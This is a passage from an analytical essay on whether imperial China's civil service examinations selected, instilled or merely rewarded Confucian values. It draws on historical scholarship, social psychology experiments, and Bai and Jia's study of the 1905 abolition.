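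Hurried examiners also needed quick ways to tell papers apart. Elman notes that the fixed layout of the eight-legged essay, the standard form from the late fifteenth century, helped them grade efficiently, and that the rules of regulated verse gave them another tool once poetry returned to the examinations in the eighteenth century. Examiners could spot a breach of form faster than a shallow view of righteousness, so the more tired they were, the more the result depended on whether the candidate had followed the formal rules.

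### Patience, diligence and deference

That dependence on rules supports the best case for selection. Even if the papers revealed little about moral belief, they may have revealed traits that a ruler could use. A candidate had to memorize a large body of text in childhood, practise a rigid form for years, accept correction, and explain the sages in the sages' own voice before offering any thoughts of his own. Most boys who could not bear this dropped out before an examiner saw their work. If diligence had a correlation of 0.4 with success and 5% of candidates passed, the successful men would be 0.82 standard deviations above the average candidate in diligence. For a moral value with a correlation of 0.1, the difference would be 0.21. Both correlations are guesses, but the first was probably larger, since diligence helped a man to pass and private honesty didn't.

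Rulers could also want men who had passed the examinations for reasons unrelated to their inner virtue. In the ninth century, after decades of trouble with rebellious generals, Tang emperors often sent civilian officials to govern the provinces. A degree may have helped a man get such a post, because a family that had spent years and money preparing a son for the dynasty's examinations had a stake in the dynasty's survival. That stake could make the son loyal even if he did not believe in the *Analects*.

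Diligence and patience, however, help a man pursue any goal, and patience can make an embezzler harder to catch. Deference is more complicated, because the examinations rewarded deference to the classics, which contain standards for judging rulers. Elman observes that literati regarded a ruling family as illegitimate if it did not uphold the classical ideals. Private academies, among them the Donglin Academy of the late Ming, often became centres of political dissent. Su Jia's answer on Wang Mang and Empress Wu attacked the chief minister by expressing respect for established institutions.

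## How years of study worked on candidates

Candidates had usually spent ten years or more studying the same few books before an examiner read their first essays. Selection can explain why these men were patient. Whether the books also made them loyal, filial or honest depends on what their study involved and how they absorbed it as boys.

The fullest evidence comes from rules that Ming and Qing educators wrote for elementary schools, setting out what a pupil should do at each age and often at each hour. The rules describe what these educators wanted, and many teachers must have achieved less. Ages in the rules follow the Chinese count, in which a newborn is one year old, so they are about a year higher than Western ages.

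### From wooden blocks to the eight-legged essay

The parents of a boy born around 1680 into a prosperous family on the lower Yangzi might have started teaching him characters at three or four. They would have used characters written on blocks of wood or pieces of paper, a method that appeared in the region in the seventeenth century. The schoolmaster Tang Biao, discussed in Wu's *How Traditional Chinese Elementary Schools Organized Time* (2026), thought a clever child could learn one or two thousand characters in a year this way and start school at five or six. Han-dynasty writers had put the starting age at eight, when children lose their milk teeth. One historian of childhood cited by Wu estimates that the age for a given lesson fell by about a year per century, until children of four or five under the Qing were doing what nine-year-olds had done under the Song.

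A candidate's first book was probably the *Three-Character Classic*. Jordan (2021, *The Three-Character Classic*) describes it as small pieces of information in verses of four three-character groups, designed to be memorized and recited rhythmically. One verse is an instruction to recite with the mouth and examine with the heart, morning and evening (YellowBridge, *The Three-Character Classic*). At seven or eight he learned the tones of the language and began composing couplets, in which each word of the second line had to match its counterpart in the first. This prepared him for the parallel sentences of the examination essay.

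The pupil then turned to the Four Books. Liu Zongzhou, a Confucian master of the late Ming, planned the whole school day. A pupil first recited the previous day's passage and other recent ones from memory, then read the new passage twenty to thirty times. After breakfast he read it again until he knew it thoroughly. Between nine and eleven the pupils took turns explaining it, and the teacher helped where they were stuck. They then practiced calligraphy. In the afternoon each pupil recited the day's passage and read the next day's twenty times, so he went over every passage at least forty times within two days. At dusk the teacher told two stories about loyalty, filial piety and hard study.

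Students had few holidays. Chen Fangsheng, who taught in the early Qing, ran his school from the middle of the first lunar month to the twenty-fifth of the twelfth, and counted ten months of classes. He thought a child who spent one day at a festival would be unable to sit still for several days afterwards. Farmers' sons often had a much shorter school year, because many rural schools ran for only three months in winter, when there was no work in the fields. Lü Kun, a Ming official, argued that three such winters would make a boy follow Confucian ethics even if he never sat an examination.

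The whole canon had some 400,000 characters, counting repetitions, according to a figure from Elman that the economist Yasheng Huang cites in *The exam that broke society*. A boy who memorized 200 new characters a day, for about 270 school days a year, would need a little over seven years. That fits the account in *History of Education and Literacy in China*, in which boys began the classics at eight and had memorized them by fifteen. But until 1787 a candidate needed only the Four Books and one Classic. The Four Books have only about 50,000 characters, which a boy could learn in a year at the same pace, though he would then have to keep reviewing them.

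He did not necessarily understand what he was reciting. An early European account, reproduced in Fordham University's *The Chinese Educational System, c. 1575 CE*, describes pupils learning the Four Books perfectly while "understanding almost nothing of them", because teachers explained the sense only afterwards. Liu's timetable, which includes two hours of explanation, describes a better school. A Chinese memoirist whose recollections Fordham also reprints began school at six. In his kind of schoolroom, boys of six and seventeen sat together and each studied for himself, so one teacher could not have explained much to each boy.

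When teachers did explain the texts, they followed Zhu Xi's commentary, which was the orthodox one. Some of it had become part of the texts themselves. Zhu Xi believed that the *Great Learning* had lost a passage on investigating things, so he wrote a replacement of more than a hundred characters, and later candidates memorized it with the rest.

In his teens the boy began writing eight-legged essays, which started from a quotation and had eight sections. The writer first "broke open" the topic in a sentence or two and restated it, then opened the discussion, developed it through four "legs" of balanced sentences, and concluded. A famous model attributed to the Ming official Wang Ao (1450–1524) concerns a passage in the *Analects* where a duke complains of poor revenue after a bad harvest. When Confucius's disciple You Ruo advises him to cut the tax to a tenth, the duke answers that two-tenths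 is already too little. You Ruo replies that if the people have enough, the ruler cannot lack. The essay argues You Ruo's case throughout, so a student who imitated it practised telling a ruler to tax less.

### How study could change what a man valued

Zhu Xi's *What Children Must Know* begins with clothes, hats, shoes, speaking and walking, and only later comes to reading. He wanted children to practise proper behaviour until about fifteen and then learn the reasons for it. Ngo (2025), in *Unlocking the Treasury*, translates his claim that in antiquity elementary learning "nurtured people without their even knowing it", so that they grew up already in the mould of a sage. This is evidence that the leading educators intended to instil values and expected to do so more through habit than through argument, but it doesn't show that the method worked.

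Repetition was the most visible part of study. Huang suggests that early and repeated exposure to the classics fixed authoritarian values through what psychologists call an imprinting effect, but he offers no evidence about what candidates believed. Psychology offers a closer parallel. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977), Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino found that students rated statements as more likely to be true when they had encountered them before. Those students understood the statements, however, while a seven-year-old chanting sounds he could not interpret was not yet hearing a repeated claim. Repetition could have influenced him later, once he understood lines he had memorized and could not easily forget.

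Drilling could also put boys off studying. Wang Yangming (1472–1528), the most influential critic of Zhu Xi, complained that pupils treated with whips and ropes came to see the school as a prison and the teacher as an enemy. In his school rules of 1518, he told teachers to assign only one hundred characters to a boy who could manage two hundred, so that the boy would have energy left to enjoy them. Teachers were to begin each day by asking pupils how they had behaved at home. Wang evidently did not think reciting the right words was enough to improve a child.

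Essay writing required more of a student than recitation did, since he had to find reasons for the sage's position himself. Irving Janis and Bert King studied a similar task in *The Influence of Role Playing on Opinion Change* (1954), having some students give a talk from an outline while others listened. On two of three topics, the speakers moved further toward the position than the listeners did. A candidate wrote hundreds of essays over many years, so even a small effect per essay might have added up. But he also had an obvious motive for writing them. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students to say that a dull task had been interesting. Those who received one dollar came to rate the task more highly, while those who received twenty changed little, perhaps because the money was reason enough for the lie. An official post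 was worth far more than twenty dollars, so writing essays to win one may have done little to change a candidate's views.

These experiments lasted minutes or hours and involved American students who usually had no stake in the topic. They make it plausible that arguing for a view can produce belief in it, but they don't show how many candidates came to believe what they argued. The historical evidence consists mainly of the essays, and a candidate could write the same essay whether or not he believed it.

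The examination syllabus was narrow, but boys also met ideas from outside it. If the classics had been their only source of moral ideas, they would have found them hard to reject. Huang comes close to this view when he calls the late imperial curriculum rigid and absolutist, with no room for scepticism. But the *Treasury of Elementary Learning*, a popular Qing primer for children of about ten, drew on several schools of thought, and Ngo argues that it trained its readers to find their way among them. Its reputed author, Cheng Dengji (1601–1648), is said to have thought the eight-legged essay irrelevant to governing, though he made his living as a private teacher and probably prepared boys to write it. Elman describes candidates visiting temples, interpreting dreams and reading omens to make sense of their results.

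Even the most successful families had other sources of moral advice. By the late seventeenth century, the Pengs of Suzhou were on course to become the empire's most successful lineage in the examinations. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Spirit–Altar Prophecy and the Civil Service Examinations in Qing Dynasty China*, they explained their success as a divine reward for their ancestors' virtue, and they promoted morality books, collections of brief ethical advice that urged readers to reprint them. Much of that advice was probably compatible with the *Analects*. But a man who is honest because heaven rewards honest families, rather than because Mencius put righteousness above profit, may act differently once he doubts the reward. The classics lacked rivals mainly in public argument, where an official had to cite them to persuade the court, whatever he believed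 at home.

Years of effort could have given candidates another reason to value the doctrine. In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills had some women read embarrassing words aloud before joining a discussion group. These women later rated a dull discussion more highly than women who had got in easily. By this reasoning, Gui Youguang (1506–1571) should have valued the classics very highly. He failed the provincial examination six times, passed in 1540, and became a jinshi only in 1565, at 59. His case was extreme, but the average age at the final stage was still 32 among 11,706 Ming candidates in a dataset that Huang cites. However, Aronson and Mills assigned the ordeal at random, whereas Gui chose to keep going, so devotion to the classics may have been the cause of his long effort as well as a result of it.

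The effort of studying could also make a man loyal to the dynasty without making him believe its philosophy. Lawfare's *A Civilization of Exams* reports Huang's argument that people accepted autocratic rule because the examinations gave them a fair chance to rise through it. A candidate could think the competition was fair even if he disagreed with Zhu Xi's commentary. If he served loyally for that reason, his loyalty would be real, but it would come from how the government treated him rather than from what Zhu Xi taught.

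Families put pressure on children well before any examiner did. In the last lines of the *Three-Character Classic*, the child learns that study will make his name and bring honour to his parents and glory to his ancestors. The historian Hung-tai Wang describes childhood recitation and couplet-making as performances that brought boys honour or disgrace and gradually shaped their outlook on life. A five-year-old who recites well and sees his grandfather's pleasure may learn to care about the words or only about the praise. The same family also taught filial piety at meals, at funerals and at the ancestral altar, so the books cannot account for all of it. One memoirist recalls that girls who went to school had the same lessons as their brothers until eleven or twelve. These girls had no prospect of sitting an examination, so if they grew up with similar values, that prospect cannot have been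 the cause.

The last influence was other people in the profession. A boy had his tutor for years and often joined a master's circle later. Successful candidates called the examiner who had passed them their teacher, and men who passed together called one another "same-years" and expected mutual help. These ties clearly helped careers and, judging by modern evidence, probably changed values too. In *Personality and Social Change* (1943), Theodore Newcomb followed students at Bennington College, a small women's college in Vermont, and found that many from conservative families became more liberal the longer they stayed, especially those most involved in college life. Of all these influences, long association with teachers and colleagues seems to me the most likely to have changed what men actually believed, because it continued outside the examination hall and involved people whose respect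 they wanted. It could also spread ideas the court disliked.

### Elman's and Peng's case for socialization

Elman and Peng both argue that study shaped how officials thought, but they mean different things by it. Elman writes of the internalization of orthodox thought, and then lists "perception, appreciation, and action". This is close to the language of the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that schools reproduce a ruling class by giving its children shared habits of judgement and taste. In Elman's account, education taught men to write elegant essays, appreciate calligraphy and recognize one another as cultured, and memorization reinforced a view of government and of the individual as an elite servant of the dynasty. The claim covers much more than moral belief, and some of it is hardly in doubt, since a man who wrote classical prose every day for fifteen years certainly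 internalized it.

According to Elman, the literati had formulated the classical orthodoxy themselves, and their opinions continued to influence the curriculum. On his account, the throne and the educated elite taught each other, and even emperors studied under tutors chosen from examination graduates. "Indoctrination" is therefore a misleading word if it suggests a government imposing foreign ideas on its subjects.

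Peng gives the government a more deliberate role. She argues in her summary that emperors could not monitor officials across so large an empire, so they turned to "education as indoctrination". She calls the resulting power over ideas the state's "ideational power". She compares this education to the Catholic Church's training of elites in medieval Europe, and says it went deeper than signalling or surface propaganda. The motive she describes is plausible, because a government can pay for fewer inspectors if its officials refuse bribes even when nobody is watching.

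Her evidence that the training succeeded is a count of characters in the examination canon. She writes that "human", "heaven" and "virtue" appear far more often than anything related to governance or administration, and concludes that serving the state meant first adopting its moral outlook. In the table in Peng's appendix, which covers all the classics together, "human" is the most common character, with 4,415 occurrences out of about 349,000 (a total implied by the table's percentages). But six of the twenty most common characters are the names of states, four are titles such as duke and king, and two are "army" and "conquer". "Ritual" is fifteenth. "Heaven" and "virtue" are not in the top twenty, so each accounts for at most four characters in a thousand.

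The appendix also lists characters that Peng removed from particular books, including the names of seven states from the *Spring and Autumn Annals*. Her summary presents the counts by book, so the removals may explain part of the difference. They also illustrate that frequency is a poor measure of moral emphasis. One character she removed from the *Mencius* is an ordinary-looking verb meaning "want" or "desire". Mencius uses it in one of his best-known arguments, where he says that he wants both life and righteousness, but will give up life if he cannot have both.

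Candidates also did not read the canon in the proportions of her table. Before 1787 they could specialize in one of the Five Classics, so a man who chose the *Poetry* might have spent little time on the *Annals*. This suggests a better test of her argument. If the content of the texts shaped officials' values, men who specialized in the *Annals*, a chronicle of wars, should have differed somewhat from men who specialized in the songs of the *Poetry*. The comparison would need care because families and regions had their own traditions of specializing, so men would not have chosen their Classic at random.

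Candidates wrote about some practical subjects. Peng reprints Elman's breakdown of 460 policy questions set in Zhejiang province between 1646 and 1859. About 29% were about the economy, local government, defence, law, agriculture, military matters or the people's livelihood, and only 6.1% were about Way learning. These figures count against Peng's statement that the examinations did not test practical knowledge, but they do not make the examinations a test of administration, because examiners generally gave more weight to the essays on the Four Books.

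Even a perfect measure of what the books stressed would not show that candidates came to believe it. Elman's warning against reading the examinations as a coherent programme of indoctrination applies to Peng's account too. *Inference* adds that the image of millions mindlessly memorizing came from modernizing critics who blamed the examinations for China's weakness, and that earlier Asian and European observers had judged the examinations very differently. Peng judges the system more effective than those critics did, but like them she assumes that the curriculum produced a uniform kind of mind.

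### Dissent among men who knew the same books

Wang Yangming studied for the examinations and became a jinshi in 1499. He later told his students that as a young man he had taken seriously Zhu Xi's teaching to investigate the principles in things. He and a friend sat down in front of some bamboo to find its principle. The friend fell ill after three days and Wang after seven. He eventually concluded that people already have moral knowledge within them and should not look for it in external things. In 1518 he published the older text of the *Great Learning*, without the passage Zhu Xi had added.

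His followers opened schools and academies for commoners on a larger scale than anyone had before, and many literati accused them of heterodoxy. Private academies multiplied at the same time. Elman counts about 500 under the Song, 400 under the Yuan, between 1,000 and 2,000 by the end of the Ming, and more than 4,000 under the Qing. Many taught the ordinary curriculum, so the totals don't measure dissent. Open opposition was risky. The Donglin Academy was revived in 1604 but closed in 1625, after its members fought the powerful eunuchs at court and lost.

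Men could find grounds for opposition in the syllabus itself. The founder of the Ming disliked the *Mencius* so much that in 1394 his officials issued an edition that omitted 85 passages, including the one that ranks the people above the ruler. The complete text returned to use early in the next century. Huang's description of the curriculum as single-minded in its support for hierarchy fits parts of it, but the cuts show that the emperor did not think Mencius taught only obedience.

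This dissent is strong evidence against the view that the examinations made educated men agree with Zhu Xi or defer to whoever was in power, but much weaker evidence against the view that study instilled broader commitments. Wang disputed how a person becomes a sage, but he never doubted that becoming one was the purpose of study. The Donglin men attacked officials for failing to meet standards that everyone in the dispute had memorized. Wang's week with the bamboo even suggests that he had absorbed Zhu Xi's ideals more thoroughly than a candidate who simply learned the right answer.

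The claim that study shaped candidates' values cannot be tested if agreement counts as evidence for it and disagreement does too, because dissenters quoted the books. Testing it requires cases it would not predict, and Elman supplies some. The court excluded poetry from the examinations from 1370 to 1756, yet educated men went on writing and admiring it, which he takes as proof that the official curriculum had limited influence on intellectual life. Men with classical training also wrote bawdy plays and pornographic fiction. In the last years of the Qing, after the defeat by Japan in 1895, literati-officials who had spent their youth preparing for the examinations ridiculed them as "unnatural" and pressed to abolish them, because their years of effort had not made them loyal to an institution that now seemed to endanger the country.

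The evidence best fits a moderate version of the claim that study shaped candidates' values. Study gave most candidates a common language, a stock of examples and probably a sense that an official ought to answer for how he governed. They could still disagree about what that required and care about entirely different things. Their dissent also makes it unlikely that whatever values they shared came directly from the throne's intentions.

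### When conviction helps a man pass

The changes that study made in candidates may also have affected who passed. In *Examination Systems*, David Friedman proposes that men who had fully internalized the Confucian way of thinking could display it better under the pressure of the examination. If so, the examiners passed a disproportionate number of the men whom study had changed most.

Friedman reaches this idea by asking why a government would make its most able men spend decades studying subjects that had little to do with their future work. He argues that if it wanted only intelligence and diligence, it could have tested for them more cheaply. He therefore suspects that the content mattered, and that the system was a huge exercise in indoctrination, perhaps aimed as much at the many who failed as at the few who passed. His suggestion about conviction does not depend on the argument from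 cost, which is weak. Governments often keep expensive institutions because they inherited them or because powerful families like them, and families bore much of the expense here.

Believing in Mencius's outlook may have helped a candidate write a more consistent essay. Faced with an unfamiliar quotation, a believer could ask himself what he thought, whereas a man who rejected that outlook had to remember what he was supposed to think and work out how it applied, while tired and short of time. But tutors drilled their pupils on likely topics, and publishers sold collections of successful essays. A candidate who had memorized enough of these essays could cope with most questions without believing what he wrote. Strong conviction could also lead a man to say something rash.

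In a made-up example of this effect, 1,000 students all begin with an honesty score of 5. Study raises the scores of 300 students by three points and leaves the other 700 unchanged, so the average gain is 0.9. If both groups were equally likely to pass, successful candidates would also have gained 0.9 on average. But if 10% of the first group and 5% of the second pass, there are 30 successful candidates from the first and 35 from the second, and their average gain is 1.38. The equation for dividing the officials' gain would count all 1.38 as the effect of study, although 0.48 comes from the examiners' choice.

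Several stages would strengthen the effect. Changed men are 30% of the students and 46% of those who pass the first stage. If they kept the same two-to-one advantage, they would be 63% of those who pass the second stage and 77% of those who pass the third. These later figures are probably too high, because by the third stage nearly everyone left could write a convincing essay, and believing what they wrote would give candidates less of an advantage.

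Replacing the examination with a lottery would remove that extra gain and probably some of the 0.9, because many families paid for years of recitation only in the hope of a degree. The examination therefore affected values both by giving boys a reason to study and by choosing among them afterwards.

Friedman gives no historical evidence that candidates who believed what they studied did better, and because examiners marked in a hurry, any advantage during the examination was probably small. Belief may have mattered more in the years of study beforehand, since a young man who loved the *Mencius* would have found it easier to keep rereading it.

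## Conforming without believing

A candidate who found the *Mencius* tedious could still pass if he learned what examiners rewarded and wrote it. In office, he could keep quoting the sages and obey the throne because his prospects depended on both. Confucian teachers had described such men long before the examinations existed.

### Learning for oneself and for others

In the *Analects*, Confucius says that men of old learned for themselves, while men of his own day learned for others. The commentators read this as criticism of the second group, though a modern reader may hear praise. Zhu Xi's commentary quotes Cheng Yi's explanation that a man who learns for himself wants to gain something within, while a man who learns for others wants their recognition. Once that commentary became the orthodox one, a candidate could win office by explaining why nobody should study for that purpose.

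Zhu Xi thought that most students were studying to impress others. When he revived the White Deer Grotto Academy in 1180, he wrote in its rules that the sages had not taught people to memorize texts and write compositions to seek fame and salaries. The next year he invited his philosophical rival Lu Jiuyuan (1139–1193) to lecture there. Lu told the students that examination results depended on technique and the examiners' tastes, and therefore could not show whether someone was a gentleman or a petty man. Someone might spend all day on the sages' books while wanting the opposite of what they taught, and after passing he would think only about rank and pay. Some listeners wept, according to a chronicle of Lu's life, and Zhu Xi had the lecture carved in stone.

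Zhu Xi did not blame the examinations themselves. He told his students that a man who wrote what he really thought, and did not care about the result, could sit them every day without harm. Even Confucius, he said, would have to sit them if he came back to life. By this reasoning, two men could study the same books for the same number of years and write equally good essays, one learning for himself and the other for others, and an examiner could not tell them apart.

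The reforms Zhu Xi drafted in about 1195, in his *Private Opinion on Schools and Examinations*, were mostly about incentives. He wanted to even out the quotas between prefectures, because students were crowding into the Imperial University for its better odds. He also wanted to add a category for virtuous conduct, drop poetry, and test different classics and histories at successive sittings so that candidates had to study all of them. Candidates would have to explain the rival interpretations of a passage before giving their own judgement.

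Zhu Xi's proposal that candidates weigh several views would have made feigning harder, since they could not simply repeat the approved one. They could still have learned to imitate the weighing, and the plan's category for conduct would have encouraged them to feign virtue, as Su Shi had predicted. The government did not adopt the plan, and Zhu Xi's own interpretation later became the single approved one for candidates to reproduce.

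The rewards of passing the examinations were well known. *The Scholar and the State* (2015) opens with a rhyme, traditionally attributed to a Song emperor, promising students that they will find grain, golden houses and beautiful wives in their books. In the early sixteenth century, Wang Yangming complained to a friend that "ethics" had come to mean official rank, and rank to mean wealth. These critics knew candidates well, but they compared them with sages, and none tried to estimate how many were insincere.

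### Fan Jin's chopsticks

The best-known portrait of a man who conforms without believing is in *The Scholars*, a satirical novel that Wu Jingzi (1701–1754) finished around 1750. Fan Jin fails for more than thirty years, passes the provincial examination in his fifties and goes briefly mad with joy. His mother dies soon afterwards, so custom requires him to live plainly and avoid meat. He nevertheless leaves home with a friend to call on a magistrate, hoping for money.

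At dinner, Fan refuses to use silver-inlaid chopsticks. The magistrate hosting him learns that he is in mourning and sends for ivory ones, but Fan refuses those too and accepts only a plain bamboo pair. The magistrate has no meatless dishes to serve and worries that such a strict mourner will not eat meat. He is relieved when he sees Fan pick a large shrimp ball out of the bird's-nest soup.

Fan gives up what he hardly misses and eats what he wants. Wu does not describe his thoughts, so Fan may be a conscious fraud, or he may have come to treat mourning as a question of which tableware to use without noticing. Another character, Ma Chunshang, edits collections of model essays and insists that Confucius, if he were alive, would be writing examination essays, because nobody would give him a post for careful speech and conduct. This is close to what Zhu Xi said about Confucius, but Ma draws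 the opposite moral. Ma sincerely believes in essays and careers, and he spends his own savings to get an acquaintance out of trouble.

Satire needs readers who recognize the type, so the novel is good evidence that educated people in the eighteenth century had met men like Fan. It cannot show how common such men were or what real candidates felt, because Wu chose his cases and invented his characters' feelings. He also had a grievance, since his family had produced several high graduates but he never got past the local examinations and stopped competing in his thirties. Yet Wu himself seems to have kept some Confucian values after giving up on the examinations. He judged Fan by Confucian standards, and biographers report that he sold property to help restore a shrine to ancient worthies.

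### Loyalty without shared values

Moralists saw men like Fan as failures of education, but a ruler might have found them satisfactory as long as their livelihood depended on him.

Huang and Yang (2022) argue in *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism* that the examinations helped Chinese emperors stay in power longer than European rulers. Before the examinations mattered, members of great families had a claim to office by birth, and many had their own wealth and followers, so an emperor could not easily dismiss them. Open competition gave him many possible replacements, and his officials now got their rank from him.

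Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), explains why a large supply of substitutes should make officials loyal, without assuming anything about what they believe. A ruler needs the support of *W* people out of the *S* who are eligible for a place in government. In a simplified version, a rival who seizes power picks his supporters at random from everyone eligible, so a current official would keep a place with probability *W*/*S*. If the place is worth *v* to him, the rival must offer more than *v* × *S*/*W* to win him over. With 100 places and 200 eligible men, the rival has to offer more than twice what the official has now. With 20,000 eligible men, he has to offer more than 200 times as much.

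Real rivals needed people who knew how to run a government, so they did not choose at random. The Manchus kept many Ming officials in their posts after taking Beijing in 1644, so those officials were less replaceable than the formula implies. Their change of allegiance also fits the theory in one respect, since a man who is loyal for the sake of his post should be loyal to whoever controls appointments. But some men with the same education refused to serve the Manchus. *The Scholar and the State* describes a special examination that the Kangxi emperor used in 1678 to try to recruit Chinese scholars. He won over several, but Gu Yanwu and Huang Zongxi, the most prominent Ming loyalists, boycotted the examination. Dependence on the new dynasty cannot explain why they turned down its offices.

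The dependence account describes effects that nobody need have planned. The standard Tang histories record no aristocratic protest when the dynasty let men put themselves forward in 622, which would be surprising if the great families had seen the change as an attack.

Some of the evidence for dependence comes from the palace examination. In the ChinaTalk interview *Autocracy and Stagnation*, Yasheng Huang says that he and Yang found no effect of family background on scores in the two earlier, anonymous rounds. In the palace round, where the examiners knew who the candidates were, those from wealthy families did worse. He infers that emperors avoided men with their own power bases. This is hard to reconcile with the records in which jinshi whose fathers had held office were more likely to finish in the top three. Both findings could be right, since being wealthy is different from having an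 official father, but emperors evidently did not exclude established families.

Huang also says that ministers who fell out with the emperor were often executed in earlier periods, but typically resigned once the examinations were in place. The Ming fits this pattern poorly, because flogging at court became a standard punishment for officials when the examinations were the main route into office. It also seems unlikely that a man who depends entirely on his post would resign. Someone who resigns on principle probably has land to live on, or cares about something more than his position. Huang relies on more than dependence, since he thinks the examinations also made officials ideologically alike. We would expect long reigns from either cause.

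### September 1905

A test to distinguish belief from conformity would remove the reward but leave the past study in place. The Qing court came close to doing this on 2 September 1905, when it abolished the examinations at every level. A man of 24 might have already spent sixteen years studying the classics, and abolition did not erase what he had learned. If he valued loyalty to the dynasty, he should have stayed loyal, whether selection or socialization explains that value. His loyalty should have weakened if it had depended on his hope for a degree, and the decline should have been greatest in places where that hope had been strongest.

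*Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (Bai and Jia, 2016) compared 262 prefectures using the quotas that fixed how many men could become licentiates at each sitting. Some two million men competed for about 30,000 places, and a man's chances depended heavily on where he lived. The quotas had not changed since 1873 and followed population only loosely, because each county received a round number such as 8, 12, 15 or 20. The paper's supplement gives the example of Qingzhou and Xuzhou, which had about four million people each. Qingzhou had eleven counties and Xuzhou eight, so Qingzhou had 51 places per million people and Xuzhou had 42.

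They measured revolutionary participation using the membership lists of six revolutionary organizations, which give the home districts of 1,277 people who joined between 1900 and 1906. They recorded whether anyone from each prefecture joined in a given year, then tested whether the share of prefectures with a new revolutionary rose more after the abolition where quotas were generous. Suppose the share rose from 5% to 20% where quotas were low and from 6% to 29% where they were high. The increases are 15 and 23 percentage points, so the estimated effect is 8 points. Comparing the increases removes any fixed difference between the two groups, such as a long tradition of unrest.

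In the 2015 version of Bai and Jia's paper, an increase of one standard deviation in quotas per head, roughly a doubling, raised the probability that a prefecture produced a revolutionary in a given year by 7.7 percentage points. The average probability was about 16%. Prefectures with quotas that much higher were also about five percentage points more likely to have early uprisings in 1911.

The year-by-year estimates in the supplement show no clear link between quotas and revolutionaries from 1901 to 1904, which suggests that places with high quotas were not already turning against the dynasty. In 1905, with the full set of controls, a doubling of quotas goes with an increase of about 9 points. The figure for 1906 is about 6 points, but it can be distinguished from zero only when the calculation weights prefectures by population. Quotas also did not predict where the Boxer Rebellion of 1899–1901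 broke out, which suggests that high-quota places were not simply more violent, although most Boxers were landless peasants who had never hoped for a degree.

Bai and Jia also looked for variation in quotas unrelated to politics. Governments usually placed county seats on rivers, so prefectures with many small rivers tended to have more counties and therefore larger quotas. Using this and a similar accident of early Ming examination results, they got an estimate about twice as large.

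The timing is the weakest part of the design. Most of the 1905 recruits joined the Revolutionary Alliance, which was officially founded that August, weeks before the abolition. A new organization could have recruited best in places with many educated young men even if the examinations had continued. Bai and Jia find that quotas did not predict who joined in July and August but did predict who joined later. This weakens the objection, but two months is a short baseline. The lack of an effect in 1904 is also puzzling, because the court had approved a plan that January to phase out the examinations over a decade, so young candidates' prospects had worsened well before September 1905. They may have expected to pass before the examinations ended, or there may have been no large organization for them to join.

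### Reading values from a revolt

This result fits the view that many candidates were loyal to the dynasty because they had prospects. It would be surprising if most had valued loyalty enough to remain loyal after losing the chance of a career. Bai and Jia favour a similar explanation, that the people who turned to revolution were those who had hoped to enter the elite. Among their measures of prospects, the entry-level quota mattered, but a prefecture's record of producing jinshi and high officials did not.

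But Bai and Jia's data describe prefectures, and one recruit was enough to change a prefecture's score for the year. Nobody knows how many of the revolutionaries had been candidates. Bai and Jia found biographies for 63 leaders of the Alliance. Of the 29 who joined before 1905, 12 had only a traditional education, compared with 20 of the 34 who joined later. In so small a group, that difference could easily be due to chance. Hu Hanmin, one of the leaders, later asked "who would have followed the revolution if the exam were not abolished?" According to Jia's slides on the study, he had passed the provincial examination in 1900, so abolition did not take away his chance at a first degree.

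Even if all 1,277 revolutionaries had been candidates, they would have made up fewer than one in 1,500 of those who competed at a sitting. From an effect on the few men closest to rebellion, we can infer little about what the other candidates believed. They may have been loyal, frightened or busy looking for work.

A sincere Confucian might even have had more reason to rebel. Mencius taught that a ruler could forfeit his position, and a court that abandoned the classics as a qualification for office had betrayed the men who believed in them. Prefectures with high quotas probably had more believers as well as more careerists. The Alliance's aims count against this explanation, since it wanted a republic and had no plan to bring the classics back. But it also wanted to drive out the Manchus, and a man could find support for that in the classics. In the supplement, quotas did not predict whether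 a member of the 1912 parliament belonged to the Kuomintang, the most radical party. This suggests that high-quota places differed more in how many politically active men they produced than in what those men believed.

Whether a man joined a revolution also doesn't show whether he was honest, and honesty matters more in most accounts of good officials. *The Making of Bad Gentry* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) offers more direct evidence on honesty. Local elites collected tax surcharges to pay for public works, and before 1905 a man who stole from these funds could lose his candidacy for higher status. Abolishing the examinations removed that penalty. Protests against local elites then increased more in prefectures where the prospects of promotion had been better. If the protesters' complaints were accurate, some of these men had behaved well because they hoped to be promoted.

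This is probably the best evidence for feigned conformity, because it concerns how men treated people who had no power over their careers, but it is indirect. The protests show that villagers were angry, but they may have been angry with honest collectors, since the government was raising new taxes for schools and police in the same years. The collectors may also have been different men from before.

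### Men who began for the career

A man who stops behaving well when the reward ends may still have believed in what he was doing. Suppose that each of 100 men gives up 5 units of benefit by being honest, and that the hope of promotion is worth 10. Thirty of them value honesty for its own sake at 7, fifty at 3 and twenty at 0. All 100 are honest while the hope lasts. When it disappears, only the first thirty stay honest, because only they value honesty more than what they give up for it. An observer who assumed that all seventy of the others had been pretending would be wrong about fifty of them, who did value honesty, but at less than the 5 units they would lose by it.

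Ambition was not a sign of cynicism either. Mencius compared a scholar who loses his office to a lord who loses his state, and Confucians generally saw government as the place where a man put his self-cultivation to use. A man who badly wanted a post might have wanted it for the salary, the good he could do, or both, and might not have known himself which mattered more.

The prospect of advancement can also change what people sincerely want. *Meritocracy as Authoritarian Cooptation*, a study of the civil service examination in China today, found that college graduates eligible to take it saw better chances of upward mobility and therefore wanted less redistribution. They may be sincere, but their opinion does not count as internalized because it might change again if the chance disappeared.

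Many men's reasons for conforming must also have changed over a lifetime, especially if effort itself makes people value what they worked for. Liu Dapeng, a provincial graduate in a Shanxi village, had tried for the highest degree and failed. He heard within days that the examinations had been abolished, and wrote in his diary that year that he feared disasters would follow. Henrietta Harrison's *The Man Awakened from Dreams* (2005) draws on the diary, which he kept until 1942. It describes how he farmed and ran small coal mines to support his family, and kept trying to live as a filial and upright Confucian for decades after his degree had lost most of its use.

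Zhu Xi told his students that when he sat the examination as a teenager, he talked nonsense using ideas he had picked up from a Buddhist monk, and that this persuaded the examiner to pass him.

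## Comparisons that separate the filter from the study

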